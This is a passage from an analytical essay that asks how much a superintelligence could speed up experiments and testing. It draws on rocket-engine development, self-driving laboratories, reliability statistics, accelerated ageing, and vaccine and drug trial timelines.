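Some of Noyron's predictions were wrong. In a preliminary test without combustion, the pressure lost in the cooling channels was much higher than expected. Only 0.583 kilograms of fluid per second flowed through the engine, instead of the intended 0.67. The printed copper was rougher than assumed, and some of the channels were only 0.8 millimetres wide. The engine had enough margin to work anyway, and the company used the measurements to correct Noyron.

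LEAP 71's later record is good but mixed. A 5-kilonewton aerospike, an engine whose exhaust flows around a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle, also fired on the first attempt, according to Fraunhofer ILT, one of the company's partners. LEAP 71 then tested two larger engines that burned methane, which is harder to model because its density changes a lot with temperature and pressure. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that the one with an ordinary nozzle ran steadily, while the aerospike reached full pressure but completed only one burn because of start-up problems. By then LEAP 71 had been testing about one engine a month for 18 months. Its next aerospike, designed for ten times the thrust, was printed successfully on the first build, which shows only that it can be manufactured (3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and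 HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine*). The customer, Aspire Space (2026), announced in March that firing tests would follow later in the year.

The F-1 engine, which powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, had more than 1,300 times the thrust of LEAP 71's first engine. Its development shows how badly a first design can fail. Pressure waves can form in the burning gas of a rocket engine, and if the fuel burns faster where the pressure is higher, the burning strengthens the waves. In the F-1, waves travelled around the chamber about 500 times a second. Sonny Morea, who managed the engine's development, recalled in a NASA article that the waves could burn through the chamber in milliseconds.

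*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) collects the test records. Of 44 early tests in 1959 and 1960, 20 became unstable without any deliberate disturbance. Engineers carried out about 3,200 full-scale tests, some 2,000 of them in a programme from 1962 to 1966 to cure the instability. They tried 14 patterns of holes for spraying fuel and oxygen into the chamber, combined with 15 arrangements of baffles, the metal dividers that break up pressure waves. They also set off small bombs inside running engines to check that a design could recover. The programme cured the instability, and 65 of the engines flew on 13 Saturn V rockets without any recurrence.

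An ordinary safety margin, such as 50%, would have been far too small to save the early engines, because the swings in chamber pressure were often larger than the average pressure. Margins protect against errors in estimating the effects that a designer has included, but they may be useless against an effect that the designer has left out or can't calculate.

Oefelein and Yang found that conditions that calmed the waves faster also generally made the engine slightly less efficient. The final version produced about 92% of the theoretical maximum thrust for the propellant it used, though the shortfall came mainly from incomplete mixing of the gases.

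It's hard to know how many of the 2,000 tests a superintelligence would have needed. Research on the problem had barely begun when work on the F-1 started, and even in 1993 Oefelein and Yang considered full-scale tests the most reliable source of information. But an earlier engine with a curved injector plate had not had the instability, and Morea's team rejected that shape only because development had gone too far to change it. A better designer might have chosen it at the start.

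Another way to avoid the problem is to use many small engines. The Soviet Union put 30 on the first stage of its N1 Moon rocket, and all four launches failed. Making 30 engines work together was also hard, and the designers never test-fired the complete stage on the ground.

### The two bombs of 1945

The two atomic bombs used in 1945 came from the same laboratory, so the designers' intelligence can't explain why only one needed a full test. The United States used a uranium bomb against Hiroshima on 6 August without ever having exploded one like it. The plutonium bomb used against Nagasaki three days later had a more complicated design, which scientists had tested in New Mexico on 16 July.

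Scientists trusted the uranium bomb without testing it because its design was simple and they had measured the relevant properties of its materials separately. A test was also impractical because the plants had produced only enough uranium for one bomb. But the simple design used this scarce uranium very inefficiently. The plutonium design used its material much more efficiently, but its designers were not confident enough in their calculations to rely on it untested.

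This comparison supports Drexler's view that people can choose designs that need less testing. It also suggests that such designs become less attractive as performance matters more. In this case, the extra test took months to prepare and one day to run.

### Measuring around the unknown

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has used a toy car track to teach people how to succeed on the first try. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* describes the exercise through two fictional participants, based on real workshops. A metal ball will roll down the track, off a table and onto the floor, and the participants have to place a cup where it will land. They may measure anything and try parts of the run, but they get only one full attempt.

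Alison, the first participant, calculates how fast the ball will leave the track. She first assumes that all the energy from its fall goes into forward motion, then remembers that a rolling ball also spins. For a solid ball rolling without slipping, accounting for the spin lowers the calculated speed by about 15%. She notices that the track bends but decides that this can't matter much. She leaves it out because it would be hard to calculate, and the ball misses the cup.

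Robert, the second participant, films the ball rolling down the track and has someone stop it at the end. He also notices the bending and doesn't know how to calculate its effect. But he realises that the track affects where the ball lands only through the speed at which the ball leaves it, which he can measure from the video. He has already checked that the ball falls through the air as the textbooks predict, so he calculates where it will land from that speed, and his ball goes into the cup.

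Only about 5 to 15% of real participants succeed, and about half of those successes are luck. Only about four people tried measuring the ball's speed from video, and around half of them succeeded. The ball lands in the same place every time, so the failures come from the participants' methods rather than from chance.

Robert never found out how the track worked, and Wentworth doesn't establish whether the bending was the main reason for Alison's error. The engineers of NTS-2 similarly measured the total change in their clock's rate, which they could correct without knowing how much of it came from gravity and how much from speed. A superintelligence could use the same method to avoid long investigations of complicated parts, provided it could measure their outputs.

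But Robert's measurement was almost a full test. The rules discouraged trial runs covering much more than half of the ball's path, and one reader thought rolling the ball to the end of the track felt like cheating. When asked whether the exercise was possible without doing that, Wentworth said it seemed much harder.

The method also requires a point where the problem can be divided. The ball problem can be divided where the ball leaves the track for good, because nothing that happens in the air can change what happened on the track. The F-1's engineers tried to divide their problem by building a flat test engine that was essentially a slice of the full chamber. It helped them study how the fuel sprayed and mixed, but the destructive waves travelled around the whole chamber, and the burning gas kept adding energy to them. No single measurement at the edge of a slice could represent the rest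 of the engine, and the full-scale tests continued for another three years.

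## How much faster experiments can become

The F-1's engineers ran thousands of tests because they could neither calculate the pressure waves nor design around them. A superintelligence in the same position could try to get answers sooner by learning more from each test, running tests in parallel, making each test faster, or replacing slow tests with quicker substitutes. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests versions of all four, as well as ways to avoid testing altogether.

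### Learning more from each test

Suppose a chemist has 1,024 candidate catalysts, exactly one of them works, and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time would take about 43 years on average. But the chemist could test 512 of them together in one pot, and whether the reaction runs would show which half contains the working catalyst. Each later test can halve the remaining candidates again, so the search takes ten months, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

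Halving works best because its result is the hardest to predict. A reliable yes-or-no test with probability p of a yes provides an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information, which is one bit when p is a half. For a test of a single catalyst, p is 1/1,024 and the average is only 0.011 bits, because the chemist can already be almost sure that the answer will be no.

Tests with more possible results can find the right candidate in fewer measurements. If each measurement could separate the remaining candidates into 32 equal groups, two measurements would find the right one among 1,024, because 32 × 32 = 1,024.

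Yudkowsky and Soares suggest running many complicated tests at once, much like the mixed pot, and untangling the results by reasoning. This suits a mind that thinks much faster than experiments run, but it fails when the things being tested interfere with each other. If one catalyst poisons another, the reaction may not run even though the right catalyst is present, and no amount of reasoning about that one result will reveal that it was there.

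Robots already choose their own tests in roughly this way. Chemistry World's *Autonomous platform engineers enhanced proteins* describes one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison that could combine 34 pieces of DNA to make 1,352 different proteins. It started with heat-tolerance measurements for only six of them. After each test, it updated its predictions and chose what to make next. It eventually found proteins that withstood temperatures at least 12°C higher than the natural ones it started from.

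### Running tests in parallel

The chemist can shorten the catalyst search from ten months to one by running ten tests at the same time. Each candidate gets a number from 0 to 1,023, written as ten binary digits. The first pot gets every candidate whose first digit is 1, the second gets every candidate whose second digit is 1, and so on up to the tenth. If the working catalyst is number 5, or 0000000101, only the eighth and tenth pots will react, so the chemist can read its number from which pots reacted.

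This works because the chemist can choose all ten tests before seeing any results. It also requires that only one catalyst works. If numbers 1 and 2 both worked, the ninth and tenth pots would react and the results would point to number 3, which doesn't work. Halving the candidates each month would still have found one of the two.

Parallel testing requires many more tests when each question depends on the last answer, as it often does in engineering. Suppose designing a machine involves ten choices with ten options each, and the best option for each choice depends on the choices before it. An engineer who settles one choice at a time needs ten rounds of ten tests. To settle two choices in one round, the engineer has to test all 100 combinations.

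| Choices settled in each round | Rounds | Tests in each round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| 5 | 2 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion |

Cutting the number of rounds from ten to five takes only five times as many tests, which a rich civilisation would gladly run, but cutting it from two to one takes 50,000 times as many. The first extra laboratories therefore shorten such a project a great deal, while later ones hardly shorten it at all.

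Better predictions would greatly change these numbers. If a superintelligence could rule out all but two options for each choice before testing, it could test every remaining combination in a single round of 1,024 tests. The extra laboratories would then be far more useful, which seems to me the best reason to expect intelligence to shorten experimental phases by more than faster thinking alone would.

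Some tests also need scarce people or equipment. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that clinical trials need volunteers, and that treatments tailored to small groups of patients would leave fewer volunteers for each trial. Particle physicists can't run a thousand collider experiments side by side, because each collider takes years to build.

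### Speed and size

Small things can repeat a motion more often than large ones because they have less distance to cover. A vibration crosses a stiff ceramic at roughly 10,000 metres per second whatever the size of the piece. It can travel to the far end and back about 500,000 times a second in a piece one centimetre long, and about 50 billion times a second in a piece 100 nanometres long. The piece is 100,000 times shorter, so the frequency is 100,000 times higher. Moving parts follow the same rule if they keep the same speed.

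Shrinking an experiment speeds up mixing even more. The time a dissolved molecule takes to drift through still liquid grows with the square of the distance, so it drifts a centimetre through water in roughly a day and a tenth of a millimetre in roughly ten seconds. Heat spreads in the same way, so chemists can mix and heat tiny droplets much faster than the liquid in a flask. *Autonomous Nanomedicine* describes a device with eight microscopic mixers that makes 1,000 to 1,200 different batches of drug-carrying particles an hour.

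Finding out what those particles do in a body takes much longer. Cells don't divide any faster in a smaller dish. Growing a billion cells from one takes about 30 doublings, which is five hours for bacteria that double every ten minutes but a month for human cells that divide once a day. A mouse needs about three weeks to produce young. Shrinking a furnace doesn't help much either. A small one heats up sooner, but the atoms in the powder being heated still have to move from grain to grain, and how long that takes depends on the temperature and the size of the grains, not the size of the furnace.

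Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes the same point about cells and chemical reactions, and concludes that laboratory work limits how fast much of science can progress. But people can sometimes avoid the slow process. Biologists used to make a new protein by putting its DNA into living cells and waiting for them to grow. With cell-free protein synthesis, they mix the DNA with the contents of broken cells and can have the protein within a day.

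Yudkowsky and Soares go further and imagine a single bacterium that makes every drug an AI tests, or one that responds to radio signals, so that the AI would not have to wait for people to carry out its instructions. Such bacteria would remove delays in ordering and handling, but developing them first would presumably take some experiments, and a drug made this way would take just as long to act on a patient.

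### Laboratories that run themselves

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. Existing labs give some idea of how much of an experimental phase is spent waiting for physical processes to finish.

PoLARIS, at North Carolina State University, benefits from working at a small scale. It makes light-emitting crystals a few billionths of a metre thick, and each recipe reacts inside its own tiny droplet as it flows through the machine. Instruments measure how brightly the crystals glow, and software adjusts the ingredients, temperature and reaction time. The work appeared in Nature Communications in May 2026. NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* reports that PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, and found a brighter recipe among billions of possible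 ones. Researchers had chosen the starting ingredients and the goal. A search this sparse can succeed only if similar recipes usually give similar results, so that each experiment helps predict the results of recipes like it.

AutoDNA, an automated lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, handles longer procedures. A person types a request, and a team of AI agents plans the experiment, writes the code for more than 20 kinds of instrument and runs them. People only restock chemicals and service the machines, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026). An earlier paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes the lab's most complicated job, storing a 46-byte quotation in DNA and reading it back. This took 9,365 machine steps over 162.9 hours, or almost a week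 at about a minute per step.

Much of AutoDNA's gain in speed comes from scheduling. Running similar procedures together cut one set of experiments from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7, making it about 3.6 times faster, though the published version gives a speed-up of 3.2 times for running procedures together. When three users with different requests shared the machines, the saving was smaller, from 472.7 minutes to 303.9. The two busiest instruments were then in use about 80% of the time, up from around half. Perfect scheduling could have got only about a quarter more work out of them, and any further gain would have required more instruments.

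The most informative case for timing is a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They connected GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, to a robotic laboratory in Boston and asked it to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. The robots filled plates of 384 small wells with mixtures GPT-5 had designed, then measured how brightly a fluorescent protein glowed. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the project tested 36,000 mixtures in six months and cut the cost of the protein from $698 to $422 per gram.

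In each of the six rounds, mixtures usually had to incubate for 20 hours, and GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse the results and design new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. An infinitely fast GPT-5 would therefore have saved only about six hours of the six months. If the laboratory had been large enough to run each round all at once, incubation, analysis and design would have taken a little over five days in total.

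Most of the six months therefore went on work other than thinking and incubation. The laboratory had to process hundreds of plates, and people had to buy new ingredients, prepare chemicals, correct inaccurate dispensing and improve the DNA and the cell extract. The last three rounds took only two months. More robots and better organisation could presumably reduce such a project to a few weeks, and a better scientist than GPT-5 might also have needed fewer rounds. GPT-5's results improved sharply in the fourth round, after people gave it internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the previous record. But they had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from better information.

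A superintelligence would first need enough robotic laboratories. The US Department of Energy is paying for one with 97 robots, which should open by 2030. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, says most of the experiments people can automate are still in chemistry, and experiments involving animals are much harder to automate.

### When a quick test misleads

Engineers often use a quick test to predict the result of a slow one. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest looking for a faster test that is just as reliable, or running many fast, unreliable tests at once. Running many tests works well when their errors are independent. If each test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 independent tests is right about 98% of the time. Repeating a test does not correct an error that every run shares.

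The small wells in the Ginkgo project had a shared fault of this kind. Mixtures generally made far more protein in two-millilitre tubes, probably because more oxygen reached them. The recipe that turned out cheapest made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells, the lowest well result among the six best recipes. An engineer who relied on the wells alone would have chosen a different recipe, whose protein cost about 10% more in tubes. Smith and colleagues avoided this by retesting a varied selection of promising recipes in larger vessels. They could still have missed a better recipe if it did too badly in the wells to be selected.

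The fluorescent protein also stood in for other proteins that people might want to make. The team used one of the best recipes to try to make twelve of those, and could detect only nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well the results apply to other proteins.

In medicine, relying on a bad stand-in for the real outcome can kill people. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. The drugs passed the quick test of suppressing the heartbeats, but an American trial called CAST then tracked whether patients survived and found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

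Scale models can give misleading results because shrinking a machine speeds up some processes but not others. In a chamber a tenth as wide as the F-1 rocket engine's, pressure waves would circle about 5,000 times a second instead of 500, but fuel droplets of the same size would burn no faster. The small engine might therefore run smoothly when the large one would not, or the reverse.

Replacing a slow test with a faster one is safest when someone understands why the faster test predicts the slower one's results, and a superintelligence would probably understand this better than people do. But to check that understanding on a new kind of technology, it would have to run the slow test at least a few times. It would also find few faster substitutes for tests that must be long to detect rare or late failures.

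### The A-Lab and its new materials

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, became well known for the speed of its experiments and then for a dispute about what it had made. Its robots mix powders, bake them and identify the product from the way it scatters X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. Reviews such as *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* and *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* repeat these figures.

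Leeman, Liu and colleagues disputed the result in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). The A-Lab took its targets from databases that describe every crystal as perfectly ordered, with each kind of atom in its own fixed positions. In real crystals, different metals often share the same positions at random. Leeman and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

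The corrected paper claims 36 successes out of 57 targets. It counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, and it calls the targets new only in the sense that they were missing from the recipe software's training data. Another four results are inconclusive because the target's X-ray pattern is too similar to those of known compounds. Cleverer analysis of these patterns might not help. As with the two theories about the alloy, someone would have to make a different kind of measurement.

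The robots did their experiments in 17 days, and Nature published its correction about two years after the paper appeared. Checking doesn't have to take that long. The critics submitted their own paper two months after the original appeared, and much of the remaining delay was probably due to how journals and people work. A superintelligence could have looked for disorder before announcing anything, but only if it recognized where its quick test might be wrong. Nothing prompted the A-Lab's software to question the test.

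The A-Lab was better at avoiding unnecessary tests. It recorded which pairs of compounds reacted and what they formed. If a new recipe led to the same intermediate compounds as an old one, the software could predict the rest of the reaction and skip the experiment. This sometimes removed up to 80% of the possible recipes.

Its failures were mostly due to slow reactions, which affected 11 of the 17 compounds it could not make. The robots baked each sample for only four hours. The researchers made two more compounds by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. More heat doesn't always help, since one of the other targets melted and another lost an ingredient by evaporation.

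According to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026), the A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Most of this speedup must come from working day and night on many samples at once, because a four-hour bake takes a robot as long as it takes a chemist. The robots can't always fix a rack that jams at night, so a graduate student sometimes has to log in remotely.

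### More ideas than tests

Many scientists who use AI already report that testing is holding them back. In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published a survey of 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall warns in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that frequent AI users may be overrepresented, because the researchers recruited participants through online panels.

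The survey records what scientists believe about their own work, and fewer than half reported either change. It fits the shopping-trip argument, but it doesn't show how far testing could speed up if people invested in it as heavily as they have in AI. A growing backlog also needn't slow anyone down, because a scientist with a hundred untested ideas and a good way of ranking them is better off than one with three.

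Mathematics gives some idea of what happens when checking requires no experiments. An AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can verify every step. Hall contrasts this with a prediction about what a protein does, which someone has to check by making the protein and testing it in a living system. AI has transformed mathematics much faster than biology, although mathematics probably also suits AI in other ways.

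In a case described by Google DeepMind, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. Before they published, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, an AI system made by Google. Within two days it gave him five possible explanations. The one it ranked first was what his team had found, that the bacteria use tails taken from viruses to get into new hosts. The suggestion could have saved the team years. But Penadés knew it was correct only because his team had already done the experiments, and it's unclear how much of the decade they would still have needed to prove it.

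## Proving reliability and finding slow-appearing faults

A successful test shows that a design can work, but much less about how often it will fail or how long it will last. LEAP 71's first rocket engine fired twice without trouble, but an engine that fails three firings out of four would still succeed twice in a row about 6% of the time.

### How many trials it takes

Let R be a machine's reliability, the probability that it succeeds in a trial. If the trials are independent, it passes n in a row with probability Rⁿ. To be confident that the reliability is at least R, an engineer has to run enough trials that a less reliable machine would probably fail at least once. For a confidence level C, a machine with reliability R should have at most a 1 − C chance of passing them all. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

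To show 99% reliability with 95% confidence, an engineer needs 299 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = −2.996/−0.01005 ≈ 298.1. At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is close to three divided by the acceptable failure rate.

| Reliability | Trials for 50% confidence | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 99% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
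| 99.9% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.9999% | about 690,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

One failure during testing raises the number of trials needed from 299 to 473, assuming the engineers don't change the design. If they fix the fault, they have a new design and, strictly speaking, have to start counting again.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive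 11 billion miles, which would take more than 500 years.

These times depend on the size of the fleet. With 10,000 cars, a company could drive 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, because the cars can all be tested at the same time. An AI-run economy with plenty of factories could therefore do this kind of testing quickly. But it would have to build the 10,000 cars before knowing that they were safe, and if they were only as safe as human drivers, they would kill about three people on average during the test.

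Repairs are harder to speed up. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a company redesigns its cars after a fatal crash, the data from before the crash may no longer apply. Each fault engineers discover late can then add another full round of testing.

### When engineers already know why a machine might fail

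The formula treats the trials as the only evidence and ignores what the engineer knows about how the machine works. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing this prior knowledge could save. They imagine a company that tries to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers and is 90% sure, before any road tests, that it has succeeded. The company might have good reason for this confidence if, for example, a simple and thoroughly checked backup system can always bring the car to a safe stop.

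To be cautious, they assume that if the company is wrong, its cars are barely more dangerous than human drivers, which is the hardest case to detect. The odds that the cars are safe start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each mile without a death improves the odds very slightly, and 69 million such miles are enough, a quarter of what the formula requires. A company that was only 10% sure would start at 1 to 9 and need 476 million miles, well over what the formula requires.

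By the same reasoning, a company that was already 95% sure would not need to drive at all. This depends on whether its confidence is justified, and even a small doubt can add millions of miles of driving. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a company that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then releases a new version of its car. The company needs no further miles if it is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, but about 19 million if it is 99% certain, which would take 100 cars ten months. Even 99% may be too high, since *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that small software changes can greatly alter how a system behaves.

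Physical parts raise the same problem. Suppose an engineer has measured a part's strength and the loads on it, and calculates that it will break once in 10 million uses. Proving this by trials alone would take about 30 million trials. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the calculation leaves out some mechanism that breaks the part once in 1,000 uses. The chance that the part breaks on its next use is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the mechanism the engineer may have left out, so calculating the known risk more precisely would hardly reduce it.

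About 3,000 trials would have a 95% chance of exposing the missing mechanism. The engineer's knowledge therefore makes nearly all of the 30 million trials unnecessary, but a few thousand are still worth running. A superintelligence would presumably overlook fewer mechanisms than people do, but before testing it would have trouble telling whether its list was complete. The F-1's designers built an engine that destroyed itself because they had the same trouble.

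### Faults that take years to appear

Some faults depend on elapsed time as well as repeated use. Metal parts under constant load at high temperature slowly stretch, a process called creep. Corrosion eats into pipes and wires, and batteries lose capacity even while they sit unused. Testing more copies doesn't reveal these faults any sooner, because testing a thousand new batteries for a month only shows how they behave in their first month.

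Engineers can often age a product faster by heating it. Many kinds of ageing are chemical reactions, so the rule that reaction rates are proportional to e^(−E/RT), the Arrhenius equation, applies to them too. (Here E is again the energy barrier, and R is the gas constant, not reliability.) Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate in normal use gives the acceleration factor:

e^[(E/R) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

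Suppose an electronic part has to last ten years at 40°C (313 kelvin), and the reaction that ruins it has an energy barrier of 16 kcal/mol. At 125°C (398 kelvin) the reaction runs about 240 times as fast, so the part ages ten years in 15 days.

The result is very sensitive to the barrier. If the barrier is 12 kcal/mol, the reaction speeds up only about 60 times, and the 15 days represent two and a half years. To measure the barrier, the engineer has to repeat the test at lower temperatures. At 85°C, the same ten years of ageing take almost five months. The engineer can run the tests side by side, but the coolest one still takes that long.

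Heat can also hide a fault by speeding up the wrong process. Fast charging at low temperatures can deposit metallic lithium inside a battery, which a test in a hot oven would not show. Heating may also protect a part from corrosion by drying it out.

General Electric had a failure of this kind with a new refrigerator compressor in the 1980s. It ran about 600 compressors hot and at high pressure for two months, which was supposed to represent up to five years of use, and none failed. By the reliability formula, that result gives 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of such compressors would survive the same two-month test, but it doesn't cover longer use. In customers' homes, compressors started to fail after little more than a year because small metal parts wore down. The company replaced about a million of them and recorded a $450 million charge. A technician who took the tested compressors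 apart had noticed signs of wear and overheating, but managers discounted the warning. A more careful reasoner might well have avoided the disaster, but it would still have needed the test to see those signs.

Looking for early damage can save a lot of time. A battery that loses 20% of its capacity over ten years at a steady pace loses about 0.17% in the first month, which a precise enough instrument can detect. But some batteries decline slowly for years and then fail quickly, so the engineer also has to know whether the pace will stay steady. A superintelligence could use its better understanding of the chemistry to predict this without years of waiting.

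Slow faults also needn't delay the first use of a technology. Its owners can start using it while a few test copies run hotter or harder, so faults appear in those copies first. They would have a working machine within the one or two years in the fast forecast, but they wouldn't yet know whether it would last twenty years.

### A vaccine designed in two days

Medicine is a good measure of how long testing takes when nobody can speed up the process being tested. Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, according to Moderna, its researchers and the US National Institutes of Health finished designing their vaccine's sequence. Moderna's president, Hoge (2021), gave Congress most of the later dates in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*.

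| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the sequence | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first batch for trials | 13 January to 7 February | 25 |
| Checks and permission before the first injection | 7 February to 16 March | 38 |
| Early trials (Phases 1 and 2) before Phase 3 began | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3, up to the main result | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
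| Review and emergency authorisation | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. But most of the thinking was done before those two days. Moderna had worked since 2010 on medicines made of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, and since 2015 on vaccines against related coronaviruses. It already knew which viral protein to copy and how to get the RNA into cells. In the two years before the pandemic, it had made more than 100 batches of RNA for human trials. A superintelligence might have done much of that earlier work faster, but it would still have needed many experiments.

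In Phase 3, researchers gave the vaccine or a placebo to 30,420 people and waited for some of them to catch Covid-19. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* reports 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases. Only about 1.2% of the placebo group fell ill, so the trial needed tens of thousands of people to give a clear answer in four months.

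The trial was still too small to settle whether the vaccine had rare side effects. Four people developed Bell's palsy, a temporary weakness of the face, and *COVID-19 vaccines for patients with cancer* notes that three of them had received the vaccine. Even if the vaccine had no effect on the condition, at least three of the four cases would fall in the vaccine group 31% of the time. If none of the 15,181 people in the vaccine group had a particular side effect, the reliability formula shows only that it probably affects fewer than 1 person in 5,000. Only after millions of people had received the vaccine did doctors discover that it occasionally causes inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men.

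When the researchers reported the result, they had followed half of the participants for less than about two months. After the authorisation they offered the vaccine to the placebo group, which made a long-term comparison impossible, according to *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*. *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults* reports that more than 12,600 people in that group took it. Regulators gave up some knowledge of late effects to protect people earlier. This was clearly a good trade, since nearly half a million Americans had died of COVID-19 by February 2021.

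### Rentosertib and the record of AI-discovered drugs

A drug for a slow disease takes much longer to test. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein that its drug rentosertib blocks and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company took 18 months to get from identifying the protein to choosing a drug candidate, instead of the usual three to four years.

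The first trial of rentosertib in people began in 2021, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. The next trial, Phase 2a, had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, and its results appeared in June 2025. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a 52-week Phase 3 trial with 320 patients, the first of whom took the drug on 9 September 2026. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the trial's leader expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if all goes well, which would be 2029 or 2030.

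Discovering the drug instantly would therefore have saved a year and a half out of roughly ten. Insilico's founder now says that AI and research in China can cut the time from discovery to development from four and a half years to nine to 12 months. But he credits China's researchers and facilities with about two years of the saving, according to City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026).

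AI could also save time by choosing drugs that fail less often. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023 succeeded (88%), compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65%. In Phase 2, only about 40% succeeded. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that AI does better in Phase 1 because it has learned to predict quite well whether a molecule is safe and how the body handles it, which is mainly what Phase 1 tests. Phase 2 tests whether blocking the chosen protein helps patients, which depends on biology that perhaps nobody has measured. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* think even the Phase 1 figure makes AI look better than it is, because most of these drugs act on well-understood biology and so were less likely to cause problems.

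Whether 40% is an improvement depends on the comparison. According to ProMarket, the Boston Consulting Group considers it ordinary for the industry. The data company PitchBook puts the industry average at 29%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* notes that PitchBook had data on only ten completed trials. Four successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer figure of 45%, also based on limited data, against the same 29% average.

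IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports that no AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States by October 2026. Some have failed early. Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026) describes a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found with AI and that never got past its first stage of trials. These results come from AI well below superintelligence, but they show that getting through clinical trials has been the hardest part so far.

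### Which delays an unconstrained actor could skip

Waiting for biological effects takes up a small part of these timelines. The two rentosertib trials that test whether the drug works treat patients for 12 and 52 weeks, 64 weeks in total, but eight or nine years will probably pass between the first trial and approval. The rest of the time goes on recruiting patients, raising money, analysing results, getting permission and waiting for one trial to finish before starting another. More money and better organisation could shorten much of this without adding risk, as Moderna did when it started Phase 3 before Phase 2 had finished.

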